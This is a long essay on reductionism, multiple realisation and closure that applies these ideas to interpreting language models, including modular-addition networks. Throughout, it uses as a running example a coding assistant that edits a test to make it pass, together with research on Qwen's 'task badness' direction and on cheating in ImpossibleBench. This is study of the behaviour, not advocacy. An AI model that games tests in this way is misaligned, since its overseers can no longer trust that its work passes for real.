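Hoefer believes in universal laws but agrees that nobody can derive biology or meteorology from physics. His example is petrol exploding in the cylinder of a car engine. To apply quantum theory to a system, physicists need its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy. They put this into the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic law. Nobody can write down a workable Hamiltonian for the cylinder, and the theory has no general rules for constructing one. Hoefer thinks that the particles in the cylinder still obey some universal law, and that we can't do the calculation largely because of our own limitations.

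Hoefer accuses Cartwright of setting an impossible standard. She says she asks only for "crosswise" reduction, meaning evidence that a law which holds in the laboratory also holds for similar systems elsewhere. This differs from "downward" reduction, which explains large things through their small parts. But Hoefer argues that in the case of the cylinder she would accept only a quantum model of the whole explosion, which would also be a downward reduction. He also complains that her rule comes close to believing a law only where someone has shown that it holds, which would amount to giving up induction.

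Hoefer's best evidence for universal laws is the hydrogen atom, which has one proton and one electron. Because the two attract each other, their capacities alone would lead us to expect a collision. The Schrödinger equation instead yields stable states with the energies

Eₙ = −13.6/n² electronvolts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

An electron that drops from the third state to the second gives off the difference, about 1.89 electronvolts, as light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists get this result by solving the equation, without choosing a convenient approximation or adding separate knowledge of causes. Hoefer concludes that the law explains the atom and that talk of capacities adds little. He slightly overstates the match, because at high resolution the red line is several lines close together, and explaining them takes relativistic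 corrections. But this fits his expectation that if anything replaces the equation, it will be another equation.

He then argues that, since a hydrogen atom in a measuring instrument is much the same as one floating in a living room, the simplest hypothesis is that both follow the same law. Gravity is his other main example, because it affects everything with mass or energy and nothing can shield an object from it. The planetary machine is shielded only in the sense that other large bodies are far away.

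In her printed reply, Cartwright says that a law can extend well beyond the cases in which scientists have tested it. It holds wherever the theory's concepts correctly describe all the relevant features, in or out of the laboratory. But hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and saying that one equation covers them all assumes that a Hamiltonian can represent all those influences. She adds that physics owes its predictive power to concepts with strict rules of application, and that such concepts may not apply very widely.

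Hoefer is surely right that a law can hold where nobody can calculate its consequences. But this shows only that universal laws are possible, so his case depends on the claim that the same few kinds of particle make up almost everything around us. That is fairly good evidence that such laws exist, because an engine cylinder contains no kind of particle that physicists haven't studied elsewhere, and Cartwright does not name an influence on those particles that physics cannot represent.

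Hoefer thinks, though, that today's fundamental theories are false in detail, so the universal laws he believes in belong to a future theory. He concedes that if physics had to stop where it is, Cartwright's picture would be the more accurate one. In 2003 the philosopher Lawrence Sklar argued that the variety of concepts and methods across the sciences is compatible with universal physical laws. More boldly than Hoefer, he defended current quantum theories as close to the truth in every domain. Hoefer thinks this exposes Sklar to objections that don't apply to an ideal future theory. But nobody can test a future theory, so evidence for one is harder to find.

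### One rule, many theories

A uniform world could easily produce a patchy science. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that all follow one rule. An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is empty at the next step. One five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps as long as it meets nothing else.

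Suppose an observer of the Game of Life can see gliders and other large patterns but not single cells. In empty regions she confirms her law of gliders thousands of times. In crowded regions the gliders break up, and her theory cannot describe what happens to them. She might develop separate theories for other patterns, with no rules for what happens when the patterns meet. If she followed Cartwright's five steps, she would bet that her world is a patchwork of laws, and she would be wrong because the same rules govern every cell.

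A fundamentalist can say the same about us. Even if a few laws and the initial state of the universe determined everything that happens, scientists with limited instruments and computing power would still need many narrow theories, perhaps even at the end of inquiry. We would therefore expect science to be disunified whether or not the world is, so its disunity is poor evidence that the world is disunified and no evidence that it is unified. We know that one rule governs the Game of Life because Conway wrote it. Nobody knows nature in that way, but people do know the computations in a language model that way, which bears on whether anything in the model could be irreducible.

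Cartwright largely accepts this. In *Reply*, her response to the philosopher Peter Lipton and two other critics, she writes that "The case is still out" and that the evidence is not compelling in either direction. She expects the question to stay open for a very long time. She still favours the view that the effects of different laws may combine without following any general rule, which Lipton called "anomalous dappling". But she says that she sometimes overstates the case, partly because the idea of a dappled world delights her and partly because so many people regard the alternative as the only reasonable view.

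Cartwright's main purpose is practical. She thinks belief in a unified world influences decisions that scientists should make on the evidence for each project. In her opinion, evolutionary psychology, game theory and the search for a theory of everything get too much attention and money because they promise to be universal. She would judge each research proposal on its detailed merits, whichever picture of the world is correct, and a fundamentalist could agree to that.

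### Pluralism about science

Science may need several accounts of the same thing, whether or not the world is a patchwork. Philosophers who believe this disagree about how long it will need them. Competitive pluralism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) calls it, holds that scientists should pursue rival explanations only until they can tell which is right. The two explanations of the coding assistant's behaviour, that it meant to correct a misprint and that it wanted the easiest route to a pass, are rivals of this sort. Compatible pluralism treats plurality as a lasting result of complexity. For example, social and molecular epidemiologists both explain inequalities in health, and neither explanation has to replace the other.

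Accounts that last may still conflict, but often they don't, because they represent different features of the same thing, as a road map and a geological map do. Astronomers may model separate features of a radio source and then combine the models, and climate scientists use different simulations for global averages and for regional change. Models of the atomic nucleus are harder to reconcile. Physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain how it splits, and as a set of particles moving almost independently to explain why certain numbers of protons or neutrons make it especially stable, but it can't literally be both.

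Some pluralists think that the complexity or disorder of the world makes such conflicts permanent. Others attribute lasting divisions to scientists' different interests, or treat the models as useful tools rather than true descriptions. None of these views makes two contradictory claims both true. The mechanistic, behavioural and agent-level descriptions of an AI model can therefore all be correct only if they are compatible, as the maps are. The models of the nucleus are not a precedent for this, because they conflict.

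Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, has worked out in some detail how partial accounts can fit together. *Why integrative pluralism?* discusses how social insects divide their work. One kind of model explains this through genetic differences between colony members, while others point to age, learning or surroundings. The models do not contradict one another in the abstract, since each describes only what its own cause would do if no others interfered. In a real colony several causes act at once, so biologists have to combine the models, and their explanations can then conflict.

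The right combination also varies between species. Honeybee colonies are genetically diverse and most ant colonies are not, so a model based on genetic diversity would often fail for ants. Researchers have, however, found one ant species with nearly as much diversity as honeybees. Mitchell therefore doubts that a single theory will explain the division of labour in all social insects, but she believes there is one true integrated explanation for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants. She rejects both the demand that everything reduce to one theory and the view that any theory is as good as another.

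This sets a demanding standard for accounts of a particular event. If someone explains the assistant's edit by a rise in certain activations, the wording of the prompt and a desire to pass the test, Mitchell would want to know how the three combine in that run. She would not be satisfied to hear that each explanation is valid from its own point of view. The activations might, for example, be the means by which the prompt had its effect rather than a separate cause.

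Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters are less committed to integration than Mitchell, because they leave open whether partial accounts of the world will ever combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 2006 position opposes the idea that science ultimately aims at a single, complete account. Longino's work on human behaviour shows why such an account might be hard to reach. Research programmes emphasise different causal factors, and an approach designed to measure one set may reveal little about another. Their pluralism is mainly about knowledge, so it could be right even if the world is uniform and only the science is patchy.

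Other pluralists still seek to explain the variety of the sciences by the nature of the world. Dupré (2023), in *The Disunity of Science and the Unity of the World*, describes a largely disorganised world in which pockets of stability emerge, above all living organisms. If he is right, we should expect scientists to need many partly incommensurable ways of describing things. His view is coherent, but it faces the same difficulty as Cartwright's fifth step, because a fundamentalist would also predict the variety of the sciences.

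The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy recommends "metaphysical abstinence". She thinks pluralists should argue about particular areas of science at particular times, rather than rest their case on a general theory of a disunified world. This is sound advice for the study of AI models. Researchers cannot learn everything users want to know about a model's aims from its activations, so they have good reason to keep an agent-level description for now. That reason doesn't settle whether better tools will make the description unnecessary, and the answer may be different for a small network trained to add numbers than for an assistant that edits files.

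## What could be irreducible in a system whose every computation is known?

Cartwright could doubt that Newton's law covers a banknote in the wind because nobody could measure the forces on it independently. A language model leaves much less room for this kind of doubt. Its developers have all the weights and the exact rules for combining them with an input. Both are the same whether the model is being tested in a laboratory or working as a coding assistant on a shipping program. Engineers wrote the rules, so nobody had to infer them from experiments under favourable conditions.

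Knowing every computation makes the case for reduction about as strong as it could be. Given unlimited time, someone with the weights, the harness, the text so far and the random numbers for sampling could use arithmetic alone to work out every token the assistant will produce, including the command that replaces 12.40 with 11.90. If she repeated this for every task in a benchmark, she could derive the model's cheating rate without watching any runs.

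She would also need to know the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally this could change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs. She also can't calculate what the user will type next or what a website will return, and Cartwright's doubts apply to those events as much as to any others. But given the inputs, the behavioural description is reducible in principle.

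The agent-level description is harder to derive, because no number in the calculation is labelled "wants the test to pass". If wanting is a pattern in behaviour or in activations, someone who knows every computation has everything she needs to look for it. If what a model believes depends partly on its surroundings, such as what the shipping company really charges, she needs to know about those too. Someone who thinks wanting requires a felt urge could say even this isn't enough, but the same objection would apply to a complete account of a human brain. For everyone else, the main question is whether the agent-level description is irreducible in explanation.

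### Bridge laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, saying that one thing reduces to another means that the first can be "brought back" to the second, which is more basic. In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of how one theory reduces to another. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the two conditions in the textbook version of his account. Each concept of the higher-level theory needs a lower-level concept that applies to exactly the same things, and the higher-level laws must follow from the lower-level laws and these links between concepts, which philosophers call bridge laws.

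The theory of heat provides an example. From the mechanics of molecules in a thin gas, physicists can derive

pV = ⅔NE

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and E their average kinetic energy. This equation doesn't mention temperature. The bridge law is E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting it gives pV = NkT, the gas law, which says among other things that doubling the absolute temperature of a sealed container doubles the pressure. Without the bridge law, the derivation would never reach a statement about temperature.

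One generalisation is that an assistant will edit a test if it wants the test to pass and sees no honest way to pass it. A Nagelian reduction would need one pattern of activations that is present exactly when a model wants a test to pass, and another that is present exactly when it sees no honest way to pass it. It would also have to show that the weights turn these two patterns into an edit. Developers already have the lower-level laws, but not these bridge laws. Task badness, the direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found, might contribute to a bridge law, but it is too unreliable a sign of cheating to be one.

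### Fodor's argument from money

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that for most sciences the bridge laws do not exist. His example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. People have paid for things with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment obeys the laws of physics. But a physical description of all of them would be a long list of unrelated arrangements joined by "or", and physics has no laws about those arrangements as a group.

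Fodor accepts what he calls token physicalism, which holds that every event the sciences talk about is a physical event. But he denies that every kind of event in economics or psychology matches a kind in physics, which Nagel's account of reduction requires. He adds that machines without neurons might one day have a psychology, in which case no neurological description could cover everything that has beliefs.

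Fodor concedes that an "immortal econophysicist" who waited until the end of history could find a physical description that fitted every monetary exchange there had ever been. But he argues that only a complete enumeration could show that it fitted, and that it would still not be a law, because a law must also cover exchanges that could have happened but did not. This is a good reason to deny that economics reduces to physics in Nagel's sense. It does not show that economics is irreducible in principle, because someone with unlimited knowledge could list the possible exchanges too. It shows that such a list would poorly explain why such different payments obey the same law. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between treating the independence of the higher sciences as a matter of what we can know and as a matter of what the world is like.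 Fodor's argument supports independence in what we can know much better than independence in the world itself.

Sober, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes two claims a reductionist might make: that physics can explain every single event that a higher-level science explains, and that it can explain every higher-level law. For language models, the first claim is fairly safe, since the weights and activations together account for any single case of a model editing a test. Fodor's argument is more of a threat to the second. If models with different weights and designs all start editing tests after repeated failures, a separate calculation for each would not explain why they share this behaviour.

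### One reduction for each kind of system

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, accepted that the same mental state can have different physical bases but did not think this ruled out reduction. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) proposes matching each mental state to a physical state separately for each type of physical structure. Pain might be one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and something else in Martians. Within each type, a creature would be in pain if and only if it was in the corresponding state.

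Physicists already accept a reduction of temperature that holds for only some systems. The bridge law E = (3/2)kT applies to molecules, but the radiation inside a hot, empty oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Physicists don't conclude from this that the temperature of a gas is irreducible. Similarly, a researcher could try to reduce Qwen's aims to its activations and leave other models for later.

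Kim supports his proposal by considering how someone would design a machine with a psychology. To control when each mental state occurred, the designer would have to choose a physical state that occurs in the machine exactly when the mental state does. This is true of a machine designed part by part, but developers train a language model by rewarding its outputs and never decide which activations will amount to wanting something. If a model has aims, each might correspond to a large and varied collection of activation patterns. Kim allows for this by saying that the physical state may be a list of alternatives. But a long enough list within a single model would explain as little as Fodor's list of payments.

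His proposal also becomes less attractive as the types get narrower. If every newly trained model is its own type, researchers will have to redo the reduction for each one, and they will still have no explanation of what the models have in common. Experiments can help settle how narrow the types need to be.

### The clock and the pizza

Small networks that do arithmetic are a good test case because researchers can examine every neuron. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described how one such network worked when Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many networks to add modulo 59 for *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They used two main designs. In one, attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, worked normally, and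 in the other it stayed constant. Networks of both designs learned to add perfectly. The ones they analysed most closely all represented the numbers as points on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two designs then used those points differently.

The network with normal attention appeared to use the "clock" algorithm. To add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock, turn each number into an angle at 30° per hour. That gives 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°. Since 360° is a full turn, this is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to add the angles using formulas such as

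cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which require it to multiply its two inputs together.

The network with constant attention used the "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07). Measured from the centre of the circle, its angle is 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The numbers 5 and 8 have the same answer, but their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for its ordinary layers to compute than products.

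The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three it got 91.4%, while the network with normal attention got 100%. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

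Two networks with almost the same design, trained on the same sums, gave the same answers by different procedures, which looks like strong support for Fodor. Kim would have to treat them as separate types, and networks between the two designs may have mixed the procedures. Even these types might not cover every network, because only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

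But the two networks behave identically only in their final answers. Each network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. In the pizza network, the score for the right answer shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, that score would be about 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.71 for 5 + 8, whereas in the clock network it would be 1 for both. So we could tell the two networks apart with a behavioural description that included the scores.

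### One algorithm behind both?

Two years later, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem says that if the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, one can add modulo each factor separately and combine the results. Take 45 + 56 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. Divided by 7, 45 and 56 leave remainders of 3 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 3. Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, so the answer must leave 10. The only number below 91 that meets both conditions is 10, which matches ordinary addition, since 45 + 56 = 101 is 10 more than 91.

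This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something looser. Groups of neurons each respond to a wave of a certain frequency, and each group favours a set of answers that includes the right one. To see how this works, add 45 and 24 modulo 59, which gives 10. If each group scores a candidate answer k with

cos(2πf(k − 10)/59)

then a group with frequency f = 17 gives 10 a score of 1, but it gives 17 a score of 0.99, so it barely distinguishes them. A group with frequency 3 also gives 10 a score of 1, but gives 17 a score of −0.62. Together they give 10 a total of 2 and 17 a total of 0.38. Each group narrows down the answer, much as each remainder does in the exact theorem, and the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

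McCracken and colleagues found such waves in the first layer of networks of several designs and depths. They could usually replace the neurons' real responses with fitted waves without making the network less accurate, though deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common. But the claim that they share a single algorithm is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm is defined so broadly. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the theorem linking neurons to the algorithm applies to any neuron with a wave-like response.

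A follow-up paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), *On the geometry and topology of representations*, goes further and concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the first layer after attention in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. In both, the activations formed almost the same disc, the shape expected of a pizza. A different design, which places the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, produced a doughnut-shaped surface, of which the disc is a flattened version. The follow-up shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it is not an independent check on it. Not all other researchers have adopted its conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as two solutions, though it notes the proposed unification, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking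 the Symmetry* (2026) still says that the network Nanda's team studied uses the clock.

This sequence of papers weakens Fodor's argument in one respect. He said that what is interesting about monetary exchanges is surely not what they have in common physically. In 2023 it was reasonable to say something similar about these networks, but by 2025 researchers had found a common mechanism by studying groups of neurons instead of single circuits. So two mechanisms may look different only because nobody has yet found the right way to describe what they share. In the case of test editing, task badness worked differently in Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, which could mean either that the two models cheat for different reasons or that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

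In other respects the argument still holds. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections step by step. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look completely different. So the shared algorithm is itself a case of multiple realisation. A pocket calculator also gets the same answers, without using waves, by dividing by 59 and keeping the remainder. The networks agree with the calculator because both compute the same sum, and because people trained the networks and designed the calculator to do so. No mechanism inside the networks explains that agreement.

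Whether two systems share a mechanism is a question that makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, as Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. Depending on the level of abstraction, someone could reasonably count six procedures or only two.

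Sun and Toneva also looked at language models. Given the text "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits for this. Similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, but only 0.13 between them. Multiple realisation therefore seems to occur in real language models as well as in toy ones, unless someone finds a more abstract description that covers both families.

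In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, the philosophers Polger and Shapiro say that a case should count as multiple realisation only if it is incompatible with theories that identify mental states with brain states. By this standard, a difference between two networks matters only if it prevents us from identifying the ability they share with a mechanism they share. The difference between the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition may not meet this standard, but the difference between a network and a pocket calculator easily does.

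### The exclusion argument

Kim also raised a problem about causation that applies even to a single system. It depends on the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the causal exclusion principle. Many philosophers believe that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause. According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim thought that sufficient physical causes left no room for irreducible mental causes of physical effects. Since he was sure that mental causes exist, he concluded that they must be reducible.

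In the shipping example, the exact activations on the fifth turn, together with the harness and the random numbers for sampling, were sufficient to produce the edit. If the assistant's desire to pass the test was something other than those activations, it contributed nothing to the edit. Anyone who holds that the desire was a cause must then identify it with the activations, which is a reduction. Anyone with the model's weights can check the claim of sufficiency by running the computation again, whereas the same claim about a human brain rests on general confidence in physics.

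But the argument rules out too much. Task badness is one direction that summarises thousands of numbers, and countless states of the model have the same value along it, so it is not identical to any exact state either. By Kim's reasoning, it could not have caused the edit. The activations could not have caused it either, because they depend on voltages in a chip that are also sufficient for the result. A researcher who used the exclusion argument to dismiss the assistant's desires would also have to dismiss circuits and features, and accept only the electronics as a cause.

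### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, reply that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Roughly, the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. On this account, the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others, depending on the facts, and some higher-level properties are causes in their own right.

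The exact activations before the edit fail the second half of this test. If the error message had contained one extra space, millions of activations would have been slightly different, and the assistant would very probably have edited the test anyway. The desire to pass made the difference if the assistant would have edited the test whenever it had this desire, whatever the exact activations, and would have left the test alone without it. But if the smallest change to the activations would have prevented the edit, the exact activations would have made a difference too, and there would be less reason to call the desire the cause.

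Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment on Qwen comes close to providing the evidence required for this argument. Subtracting a random direction changed the exact state but not the cheating rate, whereas subtracting the task badness direction cut the rate sharply. So how often Qwen cheated depended much more on the value along that one direction than on the exact state. The model still cheated in some runs after a moderate subtraction, so task badness made an edit more likely but was not strictly required for it.

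This result supports a mechanistic variable as the cause, not a desire. The difference-making account can pick out causes at any level, so it does not in itself favour the agent-level description. GPT-5 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when it could flag a task for a human, so the absence of that option is a plausible cause in the behavioural description. To show that a desire made the difference, researchers would have to change what the assistant was trying to do while keeping its access to the tests, its failures and its other options the same. They would also have to rule out the explanation that it was correcting a misprint.

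A defender of Kim could object that List and Menzies are answering a different question. Kim wanted to know what produces the edit, and the activations produce it whether or not a slightly different set would have done the same. The objection is fair, but people who ask why an assistant edited a test usually want to know what to change so it won't happen again. An exact list of activations is almost useless for that, because the same list will probably never recur.

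The difference-making account does not make desires irreducible in principle. The person with unlimited time could rerun the fifth turn with every possible change to the activations and work out which changes would have prevented the edit. If the edit depended on a desire, her results would include that dependence. But to find it, she would have to use the agent-level description to sort millions of states by what the assistant was trying to do.

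## How can one test whether a higher-level description is closed?

Sorting a model's states by what the assistant was trying to do puts many different states into one group and ignores the differences between them. A description in terms of these groups is closed if those differences don't affect which group the model moves to next; otherwise, it leaves out information needed to predict that move. This is a weaker sense of "closed" than Heisenberg's.

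### Grouping the states of a chain

The simplest test uses a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For example, a chain with four states can be split into two groups, A = {a, b} and B = {c, d}. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next move.

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
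| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The probability of staying in A is 0.7 whether the current state is a or b, and the probability of moving from B to A is 0.4 whether it is c or d. Someone who knows only the current group can therefore predict the next group, and later groups, as well as someone who knows the exact state. For example, starting from A, the probability of being in A two steps later is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, and a calculation with all four states gives the same answer.

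If b's row is instead 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, the probability of staying in A is still 0.7 from a but only 0.4 from b. Knowing that the system is in A no longer determines the probability that it stays there, so the grouped description is not closed. A record of earlier groups would help a little, but it would never show for certain whether the system was in a or b.

A Markov chain is lumpable if grouping its states produces another Markov chain. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's theorem that this happens exactly when the probability of moving from one group to another is the same from every state in the first group. They illustrated it with the weather in the Land of Oz, where a nice day never follows another nice day, and the probability of a nice day is a quarter after either rain or snow. A forecaster who cares only whether the weather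 is nice or bad can therefore ignore the difference between rain and snow. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

The closed description in terms of A and B is still reducible in principle. We got 0.7 and 0.4 by adding up entries in the detailed table, and we needed that table to find out that the grouping was closed. Closure means that we can ignore the detail when making predictions, even though the detail would give us the same predictions. Closure does lend some support to irreducibility in explanation, because many different four-state tables lead to the same 0.7 and 0.4, and the grouped description captures what they have in common.

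### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to systems whose future may depend on their whole past. It takes software as its model. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing. The paper compares a detailed process, X, with a summary of it, Z, and defines three kinds of closure.

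A summary is informationally closed if knowing the details would not improve predictions of the summary's future:

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

The quantity I measures how much information the past of X adds about the future of Z once the past of Z is known. It is zero for the chain in the table and positive for the chain with the changed row.

The test for causal closure compares two ways of grouping histories. The first groups histories of the summary that give the same probabilities for the summary's future. The second groups histories of the detailed process by the same standard. If both draw the same distinctions, the summary is causally closed, because it shows every difference that matters to its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that a summary is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed. They add that this supports conclusions about interventions only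 if the detailed process includes everything relevant, and otherwise supports only predictions.

The test for computational closure compares two machines whose states are classes of histories, one for the summary and one for the detailed process. The summary is computationally closed if merging states of the detailed machine produces the summary's machine. When the summary depends only on the present state of X, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse is not true. The paper's counterexample works like a fair coin whose next result is always fixed one toss in advance. The detailed process has four states, which record the current result and the next one, while the summary records only the current result. Past results don't help predict the next toss, so the summary's machine has a single state. Merging all the states of the detailed machine produces that machine,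 so the summary is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because anyone who knows the detailed state can predict the next toss with certainty.

Rosas and colleagues find informational closure in several standard scientific models. One describes gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule either moves to the other chamber or stays where it is. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the probability of choosing one from the left is three quarters, whichever 30 they are. The number of molecules on the left is therefore closed. A single system can also have several closed summaries. When a walker moves randomly through a network of tightly linked communities, the walker's current community and the size of that community are both closed. These summaries cannot conflict, since both are calculated from the walker's exact position.

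Closure is easy to achieve if a summary contains very little. A summary that gives every state the same value is closed, and so is one that tracks only random noise. For example, "the assistant is running" might be a closed description of a coding assistant, but a user would learn nothing from it about test editing. Rosas and colleagues address this by examining the summary's machine, which has only one state in such cases. Whether a closed summary adds anything new is a separate question, and *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, leaves unclear how these kinds of closure relate to novelty.

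Their neural network example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on or off. The network stores patterns, and the summary records how closely its current state matches each one. If 90 of 100 neurons match a pattern and 10 do not, the overlap is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. Each neuron's input depends on the current state only through these overlaps. If the overlaps with two patterns are 0.8 and 0.1, a neuron that is on in the first pattern and off in the second receives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, regardless of which neurons match the patterns. The overlaps are therefore closed, but this follows from a formula that builds the patterns into the connections, and developers do not train language models that way.

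Applying the test to a language model would be much harder. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the machines for large systems may be too big to estimate from data. *AI in a vat* (2025), a later related paper, examines the limits of efficient world models for testing and interpreting AI agents.

A behavioural description that includes the whole text so far is informationally closed, because once the weights are fixed, that text determines the model's activations, which therefore cannot add any information. Such a description is of little practical use, because a long transcript will almost never recur and someone would have to run the model to find out what it implies. A short list of variables, such as the wording of the prompt and the number of failed attempts, is more useful but may not be closed. If the activations improve on its predictions, the missing information must also be in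 the text, though perhaps in a form that nobody can describe without looking at the activations.

### Causal abstraction

A description can predict a system well while it runs normally and still fail when someone interferes with it. Causal abstraction tests for this directly, by comparing a simple causal model with the detailed system under matching interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as setting some variables to chosen values while leaving the rules for all the others unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition for a match as

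τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed system, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on L. The mapping τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Applying i to L and then translating the resulting state with τ must give the same state of H as translating the initial state with τ and then applying ω(i) to H.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. She can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces a value in one run with the value from another:

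1. She chooses a base input of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and a source input of 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 16.
2. In the simple model, she replaces the base subtotal, 3, with the source subtotal, 9. The model now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. She runs the network on the source input and records the activations that she thinks hold the subtotal.
4. She runs it on the base input, replaces those activations with the recorded ones and lets the network finish.
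5. She checks whether the network's answer is also 12.

A wrong answer can suggest what the replaced activations do. If the network still gives 6, they probably don't affect the answer. An answer of 13 would suggest that they hold the sum of the last two numbers, since 5 + 7 plus the 1 from the base input is 13. An answer of 16 would suggest that they hold the total. She would repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The proportion of answers that match the simple model's predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how closely a network fits such a model. Researchers can also train a network to pass these tests, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) aims to do.

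Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and no otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In a small network they built by hand, each pair has two neurons that compare its objects. One measures how far the first object exceeds the second, and the other measures the reverse. Their activations are equal only when the objects match, so together the two neurons hold the algorithm's variable for whether that pair matches.

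Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger's team could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They found the variables after rotating the space of activations, which is like giving a position by its distance north-east and north-west instead of north and east. The rotation loses no information, but it allows a variable to be spread over many neurons. They therefore say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a set of permitted mappings.

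When a causal abstraction test succeeds, the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations plays much the same role as Nagel's bridge laws, at least for that network. The algorithm may then be a closed description, but the success is also evidence that it can be reduced to the network's computations. A successful causal abstraction therefore does not support the claim that an assistant's goals are irreducible in principle.

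### Can any algorithm match any network?

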